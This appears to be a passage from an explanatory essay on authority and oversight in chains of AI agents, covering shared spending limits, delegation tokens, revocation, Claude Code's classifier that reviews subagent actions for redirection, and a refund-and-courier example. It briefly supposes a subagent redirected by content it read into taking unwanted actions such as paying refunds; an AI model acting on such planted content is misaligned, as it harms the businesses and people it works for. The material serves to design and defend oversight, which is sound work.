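A limit on a total works only if all the agents share one counter. If the orchestrator has an hourly limit of $9,000 and gives ten subagents the same limit with separate counters, the subagents could together pay out $90,000 an hour.

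*AIP* (2026) proposes a format for narrowing tokens that adds 340 to 380 bytes at each handover. It added less than 0.1% to the total delay in a real system with several agents, and the software rejected all 600 attacks in the researchers' tests. But a token can be valid even if the shop didn't owe the refund.

Revoking a token can also have less effect than an employee expects. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent that works for two orchestrators keeps its access as long as either one's authorisation is valid. This avoids interrupting legitimate work, but it also means that revoking one authorisation may not stop the subagent.

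Like Podala Narasimha's design, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that the agent doesn't appear to be the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a separate delegation token, signed by the user, that states when the permission ends. For the refund agent, the shop should sign this token, not the customer.

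These records work best when there is only one handover. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service in a longer chain trace the authority back to a person. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that one agent whose identity and behaviour nobody can verify undermines the verification of every agent further down the chain.

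When Anthropic's Claude Code delegates work to a subagent in auto mode, a classifier checks whether the user wanted that work and can block it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case something it read had redirected it. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but still returns them to the orchestrator. The warning may protect the orchestrator from bad information, but it can't undo actions the subagent has already taken, such as paying a refund.

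### A refund that involves two companies

Suppose a customer writes that her $60 parcel never arrived, although the courier has marked it as delivered. The shop's policy is to believe customers about small orders, so its refund agent pays her and records the reason as "lost in transit". The shop's software then sends a claim to the courier. The courier's AI claims agent accepts the refund as evidence of the loss, pays the shop $60 and changes the parcel's status to "lost".

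The shop's reviewer sees a small refund that followed the policy. The courier's reviewer sees a claim from a regular client, with proof that the client refunded its customer. Neither sees that the only evidence of a loss is one sentence in a ticket. If the shop audits the refund a week later, the courier's record will be marked "lost", which looks like independent confirmation but came from the same sentence.

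| Party | What it can see | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The ticket, the refund and the claim | The courier's delivery photo or location data, and what its agent did with the claim |
| Courier | The claim, the delivery evidence and the change of status | The source of the reason "lost in transit", and whether a person checked it |
| Payment processor | The refund | The ticket and the claim, which it has little reason to receive |
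| Model provider | Parts of both runs, if both companies use its models | A way to connect the two runs, and permission to do so |

The shop and the courier could see the whole chain by sharing a little information. The shop could add a common identifier and three facts to its claim: the reason came from the customer, nobody verified it, and a rule approved the refund. It wouldn't have to send the ticket or the customer's name. In return, the courier could send its delivery evidence and record that the new status came from the shop's claim.

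Existing protocols don't make companies do this. Agent2Agent, an open standard for passing tasks between agents, and the Model Context Protocol both help systems communicate, but Zhu and Cai conclude that neither establishes trustworthy delegation. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a software layer that mediates and records important exchanges between agents and tools within an application. The shop and the courier could each install one, but they would still have to agree on what to pass between them.

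The shop also has a financial reason not to mention that nobody verified the loss, because the courier might refuse to pay if it knew. The courier should therefore treat any reason without a stated source as unverified. A signature on the claim would prove that the shop sent it, but not that the parcel was missing. The courier could let its agent pay small unverified claims, but the agent should check them against the delivery evidence before changing a parcel's status.

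The status change could also count against the driver who delivered the parcel. She has no access to either company's logs and took no part in either decision. Zhu and Cai argue that people in her position need their own ways to learn about a decision, contest it and get a remedy. If the courier told her about the claim, she could point to the delivery photo.
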